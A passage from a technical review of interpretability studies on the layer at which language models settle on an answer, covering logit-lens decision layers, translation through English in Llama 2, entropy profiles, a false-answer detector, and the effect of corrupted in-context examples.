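| Mistral | 20 of 32 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.97 | 1.36 |

The paper's captions are inconsistent about whether the accuracies are averages over all the layers before and after the jump or values at single layers. Some of the same numbers appear under both descriptions. The table follows the single-layer description. The average ranks are single-layer values in any case, and they show the same jump.

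The hard decision layer hardly changes between datasets, except in Llama. This consistency is more interesting than the existence of the layer, because any series of averages has a steepest fall somewhere. The layer is 25 for Qwen and 20 for Mistral on all four datasets. For Granite it is 32 on three datasets and 33 on SuperGPQA, and for Llama it is 18 on three datasets and 23 on SuperGPQA. Llama's shift may be noise, because its final accuracy on SuperGPQA was only 0.32, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing, and with 100 questions the standard error is about 0.05.

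"Commits" describes Qwen well but Llama less well. In Qwen, the final answer's average rank at layer 25 was 1.01, which means that it already led on 99 of the 100 questions. In Llama, its average rank on MMLU-Pro at layer 18 was still 1.97. Because a letter can be at most three places behind the leader, another letter must still have led on at least 33 of the 100 questions. This matters because the paper suggests that one could delete all the layers after the hard decision layer, up to 43.75% of them in Llama, and keep competitive accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, doing so would lower Llama's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.63.

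### Fine-tuning, number of options and labels

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal tested whether training moves the layer by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama on 8,000 to 10,000 questions from each dataset. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The layer stayed the same in seven of eight cases. In the eighth, Llama on SuperGPQA, it moved from 23 to 18, where Llama's steepest fall occurs on the other datasets.

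The paper concludes that the layer at which the answer settles is determined by the architecture rather than by training. One pass of LoRA training changes a model much less than its original training did, so the experiment does not support this conclusion. The accuracies also suggest that the layers after 18 matter in Llama. On CommonsenseQA, fine-tuning raised final accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86, while accuracy at layer 18 fell from 0.63 to 0.60. On MMLU-Pro, final accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.65, while accuracy at layer 18 fell from 0.45 to 0.40. Each difference is small for 100 questions, but in both datasets the improvement appears only after the layer at which the answer is supposed to have settled.

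On QASC, the answer settled at layer 25 for Qwen and layer 18 for Llama, whether the questions had three, four or five options.

The labels had a more revealing effect. On the same QASC questions, the researchers replaced the letters with Arabic numerals (1, 2, 3, 4) or Roman numerals (i, ii, iii, iv), each still a single token:

| Model | Labels | Accuracy before | Accuracy at the layer | Final accuracy |
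|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Letters | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Qwen | Arabic | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Qwen | Roman | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Llama | Letters | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Llama | Arabic | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Llama | Roman | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

The steepest fall again came at layers 25 and 18. But with Roman numerals, Qwen gained another 0.20 in accuracy after layer 25, compared with 0.02 for the other labels. Qwen's final accuracy was highest with Roman numerals, so they did not make the questions harder. The questions and the option texts were identical, so the delay must come from the labels. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that letters and Arabic numerals are more common as option labels in training data. If so, the curves measure how easily a model produces a label as well as how it chooses between the options.

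### A dataset average and the decision depth of one prompt

Decision depth, unlike the hard decision layer, belongs to a single prompt. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trains models to answer questions about their own internal states, including the decision depth at a given token. The two measures can give quite different answers. Here are invented ranks of the final answer for three prompts in a model with eight layers:

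| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Decision depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Prompt 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Prompt 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Average | 2.67 | 3.00 | 3.67 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.00 | |

The average falls most steeply at layer 4, so that is the hard decision layer. (The formula as printed would give layer 3, where the average rises most.) By then, only prompt 2 has settled. On prompt 1 the answer takes the lead at layer 4, loses it at layer 5 and regains it at layer 6. On prompt 3 the answer doesn't lead until the last layer.

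Testing whether harder conflicts take more layers to settle requires measuring the layer at which the answer settles for each prompt. A constant average hard decision layer doesn't answer the question, because the layers for individual prompts can vary widely around it. They can also shift during fine-tuning while the average stays the same. Geiping recomputed the correct answers to the questions about internal states throughout training and found that the answers to most kinds of question changed considerably as the weights changed.

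Geiping's version of decision depth compares the top prediction with every token in the vocabulary, while a study of competing answers may compare it only with its rivals. If the final prediction is one of the competing answers, the rivals-only depth is never later than the full-vocabulary depth and can be much earlier. At layer 10, for example, "B" might lead the other three letters while thousands of other tokens outrank all four. The order of the letters is then weak evidence of the model's choice, especially since models tend to favour some labels regardless of what the options contain. A stricter version could also require the answer to lead by a minimum logit difference.

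The hard decision layer has the same weakness, since it uses only how the four letters rank against each other. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also acknowledge that intermediate layers may favour other ways of writing the same answer, such as "b" or "second", which they did not count.

### Choosing an option and finding its letter

Every reading in the Hard Decision Layer study comes from the last token of the prompt, the opening bracket. By then the model has processed all the options at earlier positions, so it could have chosen one while the letter readings at the bracket still looked random.

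Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for such an early choice in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,365 school science questions. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers used to extract one piece of information from the residual stream. One probe predicted which of the four options the model would choose. It already worked in the middle layers at the line break after the last option, but worked well only in the later layers at the tokens of "Answer: (", which come afterwards.

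That probe might have been detecting either the winning option or its letter. To find out which, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters, left the option texts where they were, and applied the same probe without retraining it. At the line break, the probe could still identify the position of the winning text but not its new letter. Close to the bracket, the result was reversed. The model seems to represent the winning option first and attach the letter later.

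To check whether the model uses this information, they also tried activation patching, replacing the part of the vector that the probe relies on with the same part from a run with a different answer. This had almost no effect on the answer letter at the line break after the last option, but a large effect at the final bracket. The choice that the probe can read at the line break therefore does not control the output on its own.

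A different patch did work earlier in the prompt. At the line break after each option, Wong and colleagues changed only the component that distinguishes correct options from incorrect ones. The patch recovered 75% to 87% of the logit gap in Llama and 38% to 45% in Qwen when they matched options by letter, but nothing or almost nothing when they matched them by content. They interpret this as a sign that the component is tied to the letter. There may be a simpler explanation. The same text is correct in both runs, so matching by content replaces one "correct" mark with another. Matching by letter puts the mark on a different option, and the model then tends to give that option's letter. On either interpretation, a judgement about each option exists before the model reaches the bracket, and it influences the answer.

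Earlier research on attention heads, the parallel units of an attention module, also suggests that models answer in two steps. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, finds the right label once it has identified the right text. They found "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last token to the label of the correct option and promote that label. Their explanation of how these heads work held only partly when they randomised the labels. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, proposes that a model first computes a pointer to the position of the correct option and then looks up the letter at that position.

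*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes "decision heads" that attend from the last token to the content of the options and retrieve the identity of an option instead of copying a letter. If other models have such heads, part of the choice between contents also takes place at the last token. This could explain why patching the summary after the final option had so little effect, since the last token could get information from the options directly.

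The clearest causal evidence about which layer determines the answer comes from Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*. They gave Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, the same question twice, with the correct text next to A in one prompt and next to B in the other. They then copied the residual stream at the last token from one run to the other, one layer at a time. The answer stayed the same when they copied an early layer and switched at layer 24. The logit lens, however, showed the largest increases for the chosen letter at layers 26 and 29. A letter's steepest rise can therefore come several layers after the answer is determined.

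Wiegreffe and colleagues then relabelled the options Q, Z, R and X. Olmo's intermediate layers first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the new letters only at layer 29. Patching gave the same result, with the new letters taking over decisively from layer 29. Layer 29 was again the key layer when they kept the correct option in the same place and changed only the labels, from letters to numbers. They tentatively suggest that layer 24 encodes the position of the answer and layer 29 the label at that position.

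One of their tasks required almost no choice between the contents of the answers. The prompt stated that corn is yellow, asked for the colour of corn, and listed yellow among four colours. Every model they tested could always name the colour when no options were given, so the only difficulty was giving the right letter. Layer 24 had the main causal role both in this task and in HellaSwag, where the model has to choose the most plausible continuation of a text. Because layer 24 has this role whether or not the contents compete, it is unlikely to be where that competition happens.

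This gives a plausible explanation for the constant hard decision layer. The datasets differ in content, but they all require the model to give a letter, and the letter appears at a fixed depth. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal propose something similar, that the later layers specialise in selecting among the available options. The results with Roman numerals also fit this explanation. Their study contains no patching, so it can't show whether Qwen has already chosen an option before layer 25.

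In a preliminary test on mathematical word problems, the researchers applied the logit lens while Qwen was writing its 10th, 50th, 100th and 200th tokens. The top token again stabilised around layer 25, although less sharply. They take this as a hint that the hard decision layer extends to ordinary text generation. But layer 25 may instead be where Qwen's vectors become readable with the unembedding, whatever the task. A second lens could help to check this.

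### Differences between models

The claim that the hard decision layer is fundamental to the transformer rests on evidence from four models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) examined a wider range of models while testing DoLa, a method meant to make models more factual. DoLa compares the probabilities at the last layer with the logit-lens probabilities at an earlier layer, and favours tokens whose probability has grown. The method is based on the assumption that factual knowledge emerges gradually from layer to layer.

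Da Silva and colleagues applied DoLa to ten models from seven families. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it raised accuracy from 0.26 to 0.32 in the original Llama 7B, which belongs to the family DoLa's developers had tested it on. Pythia 6.9B also improved, but the other eight models stayed the same or got worse. In Qwen 2 72B, accuracy fell from 0.44 to 0.39.

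To find out why, they tracked the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through the layers. Both stayed low for many layers and then began to rise sharply at the same layer. The Hard Decision Layer study also found an abrupt rise, but an abrupt rise isn't enough to identify a decision. If the probabilities of right and wrong answers rise together, the rise marks the layer at which answers become readable, and only the difference between the probabilities shows which answer the model favors. Option letters can't fully explain this result, because DoLa's version of the task scores answers written out as text.

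The timing and shape of the curves varied considerably between models. In Gemma 2 9B, the top token had a probability of nearly 1 in the early layers. In some models the logit lens returns the input token at those depths, so this high probability doesn't necessarily indicate an early decision. Because of such differences between models, a rule based on the curves of four models may fail on a fifth.

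Da Silva and colleagues compared the number of layers and attention heads, vocabulary size, attention type, and several other features, and found no pattern that explained the differences. The one exception they mention is Gemma 2 9B, which learned partly by imitating another model's outputs, a difference in training rather than architecture. In OLMo 7B, the late rise had already appeared after 100 billion tokens of training. Training may therefore have set the layer long before fine-tuning, even if a short round of fine-tuning leaves it unchanged.

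## Translation in Llama 2: entropy and competing languages across layers

Translation reveals more than option letters about the other ideas a model represents on the way to its answer, because the same idea has a different word in each language. An option letter means nothing apart from the option beside it, so letter scores can't show these ideas. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) uses translation to study Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023. English made up 89.7% of the training data and Chinese 0.13%. When Llama 2 translates the French "fleur" into Chinese, its last layer correctly ranks 花 first, but in earlier layers the logit lens shows the English "flower", although neither the question nor the answer is in English.

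### Prompts with one correct next word

Each translation prompt lists four words with their Chinese translations, gives a fifth word, and ends with an opening quotation mark, where the Chinese word has to come next. This format makes the model unlikely to start with an introductory phrase or a line break, so the next-token distribution mostly reflects the choice of word. Wendler and colleagues also used a repetition task, in which the model copies a word in the same language, and a cloze task, in which it fills a gap in a sentence.

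Comparing languages requires words that belong to only one of them, but many tokens are shared. For example, "an" is common in English, French and German. "Do Llamas Work in English?" therefore uses 139 Chinese words that Llama 2 represents as one token and whose English translations are also single tokens. The paper repeats the experiments with 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words, leaving out any that could begin with the same token as the English word. For example, it excludes the French word "photographier", which shares "photo" with "photograph".

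Most words can begin with several different tokens, so the probability of a language is a sum:

P(language) = Σ p(t)

where t runs over all the tokens that could begin the right word in that language. For "flower", these include "f", "fl", "flow" and the same pieces with a space in front. For 花, they are the character itself and the first of the three byte tokens that can also spell it.

The sum can include probability that belongs to another word. For example, "fleur" also begins with "fl", so probability for the French word could be counted as English. This probably had little effect, because Wendler and colleagues report that the source language's probability was zero throughout the translation task. The English and Chinese probabilities don't have to add up to 1, and the remainder is the probability of other tokens.

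### Entropy and language in three phases

The pattern was similar in the models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the largest, which has 80 layers, translation into Chinese went through three phases:

| Layers | Next-token entropy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | Neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese |

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the maximum entropy is about 15 bits. An entropy of 14 bits is equivalent to a choice among about 16,000 equally likely tokens, and 1 to 2 bits to a choice among two to four. Entropy falls sharply as the English word gains probability, and rises only slightly when the Chinese word later overtakes it. Someone looking only at the entropy curve would place the main event around layer 41 and could easily miss the switch from English to Chinese about 30 layers later.

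The slight rise doesn't show how that change happens, because the curves are averages over 353 translation prompts. Each prompt might pass through a stage where both words are equally likely, which would tend to raise its entropy. Or each prompt might switch abruptly, but at different layers, so the average probabilities would cross smoothly while entropy hardly changed. Plotting each prompt separately would distinguish these cases.

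Wendler and colleagues deliberately avoided the tuned lens, which would tend to show the Chinese word early and hide any English stage.

### English words or language-neutral concepts

Llama 2 may translate "fleur" into "flower" and then "flower" into Chinese. Or its middle layers may represent the concept of a flower in a form that isn't specific to any language but is closer to the English word than to its equivalents in other languages, because the model saw so much English in training. The logit lens would then show "flower" because it is the nearest word to the concept.

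Wendler and colleagues prefer the second explanation, partly because of a measure they call token energy:

E(h)² = (average of cos²(h, u) over all tokens) / (average of cos²(u, u′) over all pairs of tokens)

Here h is the residual stream, u and u′ are rows of the unembedding, and cos² measures how closely two vectors align. If the token energy E is low, most of the residual stream points in directions that hardly affect the token scores, so the logit lens can't detect it. In the 70-billion-parameter model, token energy stayed at around 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% as Chinese became the most probable language. The middle layers could therefore hold a lot of information that the lens doesn't show, such as the concept itself or the instruction to answer in Chinese.

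Low token energy doesn't show what that information is, or whether it is language-neutral. The study also includes no interventions, so it can't show whether later layers depend on the English word. One test would be to remove, in the middle layers, the part of the residual stream that favours "flower". If the model is translating from English, it should then be less likely to produce 花. The result would be harder to interpret if the concept and the English word share directions, as the second explanation implies.

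Tokenization also seems to affect whether English rises first. In the repetition task, Chinese rose together with English or faster, while in the other languages English rose first. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words, and the languages with more single-token words departed further from the English-first pattern. English may therefore lead partly because it has a whole-word token. This can't be the full explanation, because English also led in translation into Chinese, where every target word was a single token.

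### Later evidence on the English phase

Several later studies measure more than the first token of one word. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) adds up the probabilities of synonyms in 13 languages. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) scores a whole answer at each layer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, which tends to favour languages where the answer takes fewer tokens. *LinguaMap* (2026) decodes the top token at every layer for each position in a generated text, reassembles the tokens into words, and runs a language identifier on them.

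Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, repeated the translation experiment with nine languages other than English. English was a strong competitor in Llama 2. It was weaker in Aya-23 and weakest in Apertus, which both perform better across languages than Llama 2. The English phase is therefore not a fixed feature of transformers.

How much English appears in the intermediate layers also depends on the reading method. Bayazit and colleagues applied three methods to the same residual streams, using 882 questions in ten languages other than English. With the logit lens and the tuned lens, they generated short continuations from intermediate layers and identified the language. The third method, a Gaussian mixture model, learns the region each language typically occupies in the residual stream and estimates which region a new vector belongs to. The logit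 lens showed the most English, and the other two gave more weight to the language of the prompt. The gap between the mixture model and the logit lens was widest between 50% and 75% of the way through the network.

Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth for deciding which method is right. The logit lens may favour English tokens, and the tuned lens may show the final output too early. The mixture model learns from the language of the input, so it may recognise the language of the prompt rather than the language in which an answer is forming.

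The paper reports three measures that are useful for any study of competing answers: next-token entropy, entropy over the candidate languages only (a form of decision entropy), and a pivot rate, which is the share of prompts on which the leading language differs from the expected one. The pivot rate can reveal a change in the leading language even when both entropies stay the same.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, tested the order of events with activation patching. They used sentences that Gemma 3 4B translated well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the residual stream at the last prompt token from the good run into the bad run, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the vector from a good run on a different sentence.

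In six of the combinations Qian and Scherrer tested, only the good run was a translation into English. From around layers 15 and 16, the patch made the bad run produce English too, and a vector from an unrelated sentence worked just as well. The content of the sentence began to matter at layer 17. To measure the effect of content without a change of language, they used seven combinations in which both runs had the same target language. At layer 17, a vector from the right sentence raised the translation score by 1.8 points out of 100, while one from the wrong sentence lowered it by 2.4. On a four-option reading test, accuracy with the right vector rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17, and accuracy with the wrong one stayed near chance.

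Two other models showed the same order:

| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Specific non-English language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The results favour the concept explanation over literal translation through English. If the model translated through the English word "flower", that word would carry its language and meaning together, but here a signal for English can be transferred without any particular content. The evidence is indirect, since the results come from different models and the gap is only one layer. In Llama 3.1 the change was also gradual, occurring over layers 10 to 13.

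Qian and Scherrer interpret the early signal as a default to English, but the good runs in those six combinations had explicitly asked for English, so the patch may just have transferred that request. Their better argument is that the patch took effect later for most other target languages, at layers 22 to 24, though these effects were weaker. The patch changed the output from Khmer to Chinese in up to 44% of cases, but between closely related languages it succeeded in only 12% (Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish) and 8% (Ukrainian and Russian). The last column of the table comes from these two related pairs, so it is the least certain.

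### Entropy-Lens and the entropy profile

Wendler and colleagues could follow the change from English to Chinese because they knew which words to look for. *Entropy-Lens*, in its 2026 revision, does without a list of competing answers. It applies the logit lens after every layer and keeps only the next-token entropy. For a model with L layers, the result is a list of L numbers, the entropy profile:

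(H₁, H₂, …, H_L)

Each generated token has its own profile. For a longer text, one can average the profiles or place them side by side.

The paper interprets the change in entropy from one layer to the next, ΔHᵢ = Hᵢ − Hᵢ₋₁, as a change in the number of candidates for the next token. It calls this change "expansion" when entropy rises and "pruning" when it falls. The candidates at a layer are the most probable tokens, taken in order until their probabilities add up to at least 0.6.

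In four Llama and Gemma models, ΔH and the change in the number of candidates had rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.88. Neighbouring layers also shared many of their candidates. The appendix describes the calculation for a single prompt, a question about whether Claude Shannon was born in an even or odd year, so the correlations may not hold generally.

Entropy can also rise without any new candidates. Suppose one token has probability 0.95 and one other token has the remaining 0.05. If the first token's probability falls to 0.65 and the remaining 0.35 is spread evenly over a thousand others, entropy rises from 0.29 to 4.42 bits, but there is still only one candidate by the paper's definition.

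The more serious limitation for research on competing answers is that entropy does not depend on which token is most probable. If the probability of "flower" moves to 花 at the next layer, the entropy profile stays flat. Reporting the share of candidates common to each pair of adjacent layers would help reveal such a change, since the share would drop to zero if each word was the only candidate at its layer. A study would still have to name the tokens to show which answer replaced which.

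### Rényi entropy

*Entropy-Lens* also tests whether its results depend on Shannon's formula. Rényi entropy is a family of measures with an adjustable parameter α:

H_α = log₂(Σ p(v)^α) / (1 − α)

As α approaches 1, this becomes Shannon entropy. Lower values of α give more weight to improbable tokens, and higher values to the most probable ones. Profiles contained useful variation for α between about 0.5 and 20. Below 0.2, nearly all of them looked the same, because every token with any probability counted almost equally. Above 20, only the few most probable tokens mattered.

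A higher α makes the measure less sensitive to irrelevant tokens. In the diluted case of the first worked example, where half the probability moves to a thousand unrelated tokens, Shannon entropy rises by more than 5 bits, but Rényi entropy with α = 2 rises only from 0.79 to 2.78 bits. However, Rényi entropy cannot detect a swap between two answers at any value of α.

### What a profile can identify

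Entropy profiles distinguish models and tasks well. Across 12 models from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, the profiles clustered by family more than by size. GPT models began with high entropy and gradually narrowed their predictions. Llama models began with low entropy, rose to a high plateau for many layers, and narrowed their predictions at the end. These profiles came from blank prompts. In the translation task, Llama 2's entropy began high, at about 14 bits, so the shape may depend on the prompt or the version of Llama.

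In another experiment, models received short stories and had to continue them, count their words, or identify the main idea or subject. A simple classifier used the profiles to determine which kind of task the model was doing, with an AUC between 0.95 and 0.98. (AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Scrambling the words of some stories made it harder for the classifier to rely on the input text, but it didn't remove differences between the expected outputs. A word count starts with a different kind of token than a story continuation does, and the profiles may reflect that difference.

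Profiles were much less informative about whether an answer was right. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, the AUC for separating correct from incorrect answers was between 0.67 and 0.74.

### Skipping layers where entropy rises or falls

*Entropy-Lens* tested whether expansion and pruning matter for performance by skipping selected layers while six Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 models answered MMLU questions. Skipping a layer set its contribution to the residual stream to zero, and the most probable of the four option letters counted as the model's answer. For each question, the skipped layers were those with the largest rises in entropy, those with the largest falls, or a random selection. The share of skipped layers ranged from 10% to 50% in steps of ten percentage points.

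In both Llama models, skipping only the layer with the largest rise reduced accuracy to chance, which is 25% with four options. In another experiment in the paper, a Llama and a Gemma model with all layers intact scored between 51% and 61% on MMLU. Skipping layers with rises also did more damage than skipping layers with falls in three of the four Gemma models. In the fourth, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, skipping layers with falls did more damage. Its base version showed the usual pattern, so the difference may come from later training, though the paper leaves this open.

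These results don't establish that the skipped layers matter because they add candidates. Llama's entropy profiles start low and climb to a plateau, which suggests that the largest rise comes fairly early. Skipping an early layer can disrupt all the later ones, whatever its effect on entropy. The random baseline controls for the number of skipped layers but not for their depth. A fairer comparison would skip layers at similar depths where entropy changes little.

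Accuracy at chance is also a sign of general damage to the model. An intervention that changed how the model decides between two answers should move probability from one to the other in a predictable direction.

### TriLens: separate entropies for attention and MLPs

TriLens, Yang and colleagues' detector of false answers, combines the entropy profiles of the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream. This gives 84 numbers for Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, and 126 for Gemma-2-9B, which has 42. A small neural network learns from labelled examples to use these numbers to predict whether an answer is false.

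The method rests on the hypothesis that attention brings in information from the prompt, while MLPs supply facts learned in training. Entropy should then fall steadily with depth when both support the same token, and fall more slowly or rise again when they conflict.

Across three models and four question sets, the AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.94. The lowest value was for Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, the only case where another detector did better. That detector, SAPLMA, learns directly from the internal vectors and reached 0.83. The exact values are uncertain because a control experiment in the appendix gives 0.897 for Gemma on HaluEval, while the main results give 0.928 for what appears to be the same set-up. Detectors averaged 0.907 when trained and tested on the same question set and 0.848 when tested on a different one, so the signal is not specific to one dataset.

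Most of the signal is in the residual stream. Its entropies alone give an average AUC of 0.868 across the 12 combinations of model and question set. Adding the attention entropies raises the average to 0.897, adding the MLP entropies instead raises it to 0.893, and adding both raises it to 0.909.

Yang and colleagues also added a direct measure of how much the attention and MLP distributions differ at each layer. This raised the AUC by only 0.001 on average, although it should have helped more if conflict between the two were the main sign of a false answer. The three entropies may already contain the same information, but the experiment doesn't distinguish a conflict between remembered and supplied information from general uncertainty.

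The most informative layer varied with the question set. On TriviaQA, which gives the model no supporting text, it was the last or second-to-last layer in all three models. On SQuAD2.0, which supplies a passage, it was layer 2 in Gemma and layer 4 in Qwen, counting from 0. The logit lens is unreliable at such early layers, so entropy there may depend more on the wording of the text than on how far the model has got in forming an answer.

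TriLens also takes its readings from a single pass over a finished answer, not while the model is choosing one. High entropy may mean the model would have continued differently, even if it would have easily decided what to write. TriLens therefore predicts whether a given answer is false, but doesn't identify the answer the model would have given.

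## Contradictory examples, documents and instructions in one prompt

When both competing answers come from the prompt, the experimenter controls both. They can swap two documents, or the developer's and the user's instructions, and check whether the model's answer depends on the source, its position in the prompt, or a bias toward one answer. Researchers have run such experiments with worked examples, documents and instructions.

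### Worked examples with false labels

Language models can pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) examines what happens inside the model when those examples are wrong. Each prompt contained up to 40 labelled texts, such as sentences marked "positive" or "negative", followed by a new text to classify. The labels were either all correct or consistently swapped, with every positive sentence marked "negative". GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate with 40 false examples than with 40 correct ones.

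The researchers then used the logit lens to score the labels at each layer. For tasks with two labels, they compared the correct label's probability with its median across the dataset, which cancels any constant bias of the lens toward one label. Accuracy was similar with true and false examples in the early layers, then diverged sharply. In GPT-J, the gap reached half its final size between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. Accuracy with false examples then declined, so at least some texts went from the right label to a wrong one in later layers. Halawi and colleagues call this "overthinking".

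With false examples in the prompt, GPT-J's average accuracy was 37.4% for the full model and 47.7% when the answer was read at layer 16. Switching off only the attention heads after layer 16 raised it to 47.6%, while switching off only the MLPs made little difference (38.0%). This suggests that late attention brings in the false labels in GPT-J. In the larger GPT-NeoX, switching off the late heads didn't help (44.4% against 45.2%), so this explanation may not hold for every model.

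Halawi and colleagues also identified five heads in GPT-J that attend from the new text to the labels of earlier examples of the same class. On average, the direct output of these heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the true label's. Setting the five heads to zero reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with true and false labels by an average of 38.9% over 14 datasets, with only a small loss of accuracy when the labels were true. The researchers had chosen the heads on a separate toy task, so the result isn't due to selecting heads that happened to work on those datasets.

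One side of this conflict comes partly from training, where the model learned what "positive" means. When the researchers replaced the two sentiment labels with A and B, accuracy at the intermediate layers was no longer better than chance.

### One corrupted rule among correct ones

In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) used a task whose rule the model can learn only from the prompt. The examples replace an arithmetic operator with a question mark, as in "8 ? 6 = 14" and "3 ? 5 = 8", and the model must infer the operator to solve "6 ? 3". Without examples, four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models answered 32% to 42% correctly, which is close to chance for three operators. With four examples, they answered 83% to 99% correctly.

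The researchers then corrupted one example, for instance by putting "7 ? 2 = 5", which fits subtraction, in a set that otherwise fits addition. Accuracy fell by 16 points on average across all their tests, which included a second task with invented words, and by up to 58 points on the operator task. It fell even with seven correct examples and only one corrupted one. Of the answers that changed from right to wrong, 81% in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B used the corrupted example's operator. Random choice between the two wrong operators would give at most 50%, so the models were copying the bad example more often than they were getting confused.

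Jiao and colleagues looked for the two rules inside the model by training linear probes on the residual stream. For each operator and layer, one probe predicted whether any of the four examples used that operator. When one example was corrupted, probe confidence rose for both the correct and the corrupted operator, with the signal emerging mainly between layers 5 and 20. Both operators can therefore be recovered from the intermediate layers. But the probes learned to detect whether an operator is present, so they should respond to both in any model that keeps track of its examples, whether or not the two rules compete for the answer.

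For the logit lens, the researchers changed the question and asked the model to name the operator: plus, minus or multiplication. Neither the correct nor the corrupted word had a noticeable probability in early layers, and both appeared together late in the network. These are some of the average probabilities in the late layers, starting from the last:

| Layer, counting back from the last | Correct rule, no corruption | Correct rule, one corrupted example | Corrupted rule, one corrupted example | Correct rule's share of the last two |
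|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.532 | 0.393 | 0.221 | 64% |
| 2 | 0.343 | 0.123 | 0.063 | 66% |
| 3 | 0.230 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 57% |
| 5 | 0.624 | 0.517 | 0.297 | 64% |
| 9 | 0.232 | 0.154 | 0.126 | 55% |
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.026 | 0.025 | 51% |

Jiao and colleagues interpret the late layers as the place where the model resolves the conflict, sometimes in favor of the corrupted rule. The averages don't clearly show a resolution. The combined probability of the two rules rises, collapses and recovers, but from the ninth-last layer onwards the correct rule's share of that probability stays between 55% and 66%, ending at 64%. As with the averaged translation curves, that final share could reflect a two-to-one split on every prompt or a firm choice of the corrupted rule on about a third of them.

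The delay between the probes and the lens also has a methodological explanation. Halawi and colleagues point out that a probe can use any direction in the residual stream, while the logit lens can use only those that the model's final step decodes. A probe can therefore detect everything the lens can and may also detect information the lens misses, so one would expect probes to find a rule earlier even if the model did nothing special in between.

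### Heads that respond to the corrupted example

Jiao and colleagues looked for two kinds of attention head. They call a head a vulnerability head if it attends strongly to the example at a particular position and its output changes a lot when that example is corrupted. These heads are concentrated in early and middle layers. Susceptible heads, mostly in late layers, are those whose direct contribution to the logits shifts most from the correct operator towards the corrupted one. The researchers measured direct contributions instead of using activation patching because patching a clean activation into an early head would remove the bad example's influence, leaving no conflict for later heads to resolve.

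They then removed the highest-scoring heads and measured accuracy with one corrupted example. The figures are relative changes, so a 10% gain would raise accuracy from 60% to 66%.

| Model | Vulnerability heads: 5 / 8 / 10 removed | Susceptible heads: 5 / 8 / 10 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +1.6% / +4.9% / +8.5% | +10.3% / +8.4% / +8.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.9% / +0.9% / +1.6% | +1.6% / +1.9% / +1.9% |
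| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0% / +11.1% / +8.2% | +0.9% / +4.3% / +1.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.9% / +4.6% / +2.0% | +1.3% / +2.0% / +1.4% |

Removing random heads always lowered accuracy, by 0.4% to 4.9%, so the chosen heads do contribute to the errors. But the paper's headline gain of over 10% holds for only two of the four models. In Qwen3-4B, the source of most of the paper's detailed evidence about heads, the gain never reaches 2%. The tests also used only corrupted prompts. Halawi and colleagues also checked accuracy with correct examples, which is necessary to distinguish resistance to bad examples from a general improvement.

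The corruption also raised Qwen3-4B's average next-token entropy while it reasoned towards an answer, from 0.0952 to 0.1161 nats (0.14 to 0.17 bits). Removing five susceptible heads lowered it to 0.1120 nats, reversing about a fifth of the increase. These averages are low because most tokens in a chain of reasoning are nearly certain, and the increase may come from the wording of the explanation rather than the choice of operator.

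### Two documents that disagree

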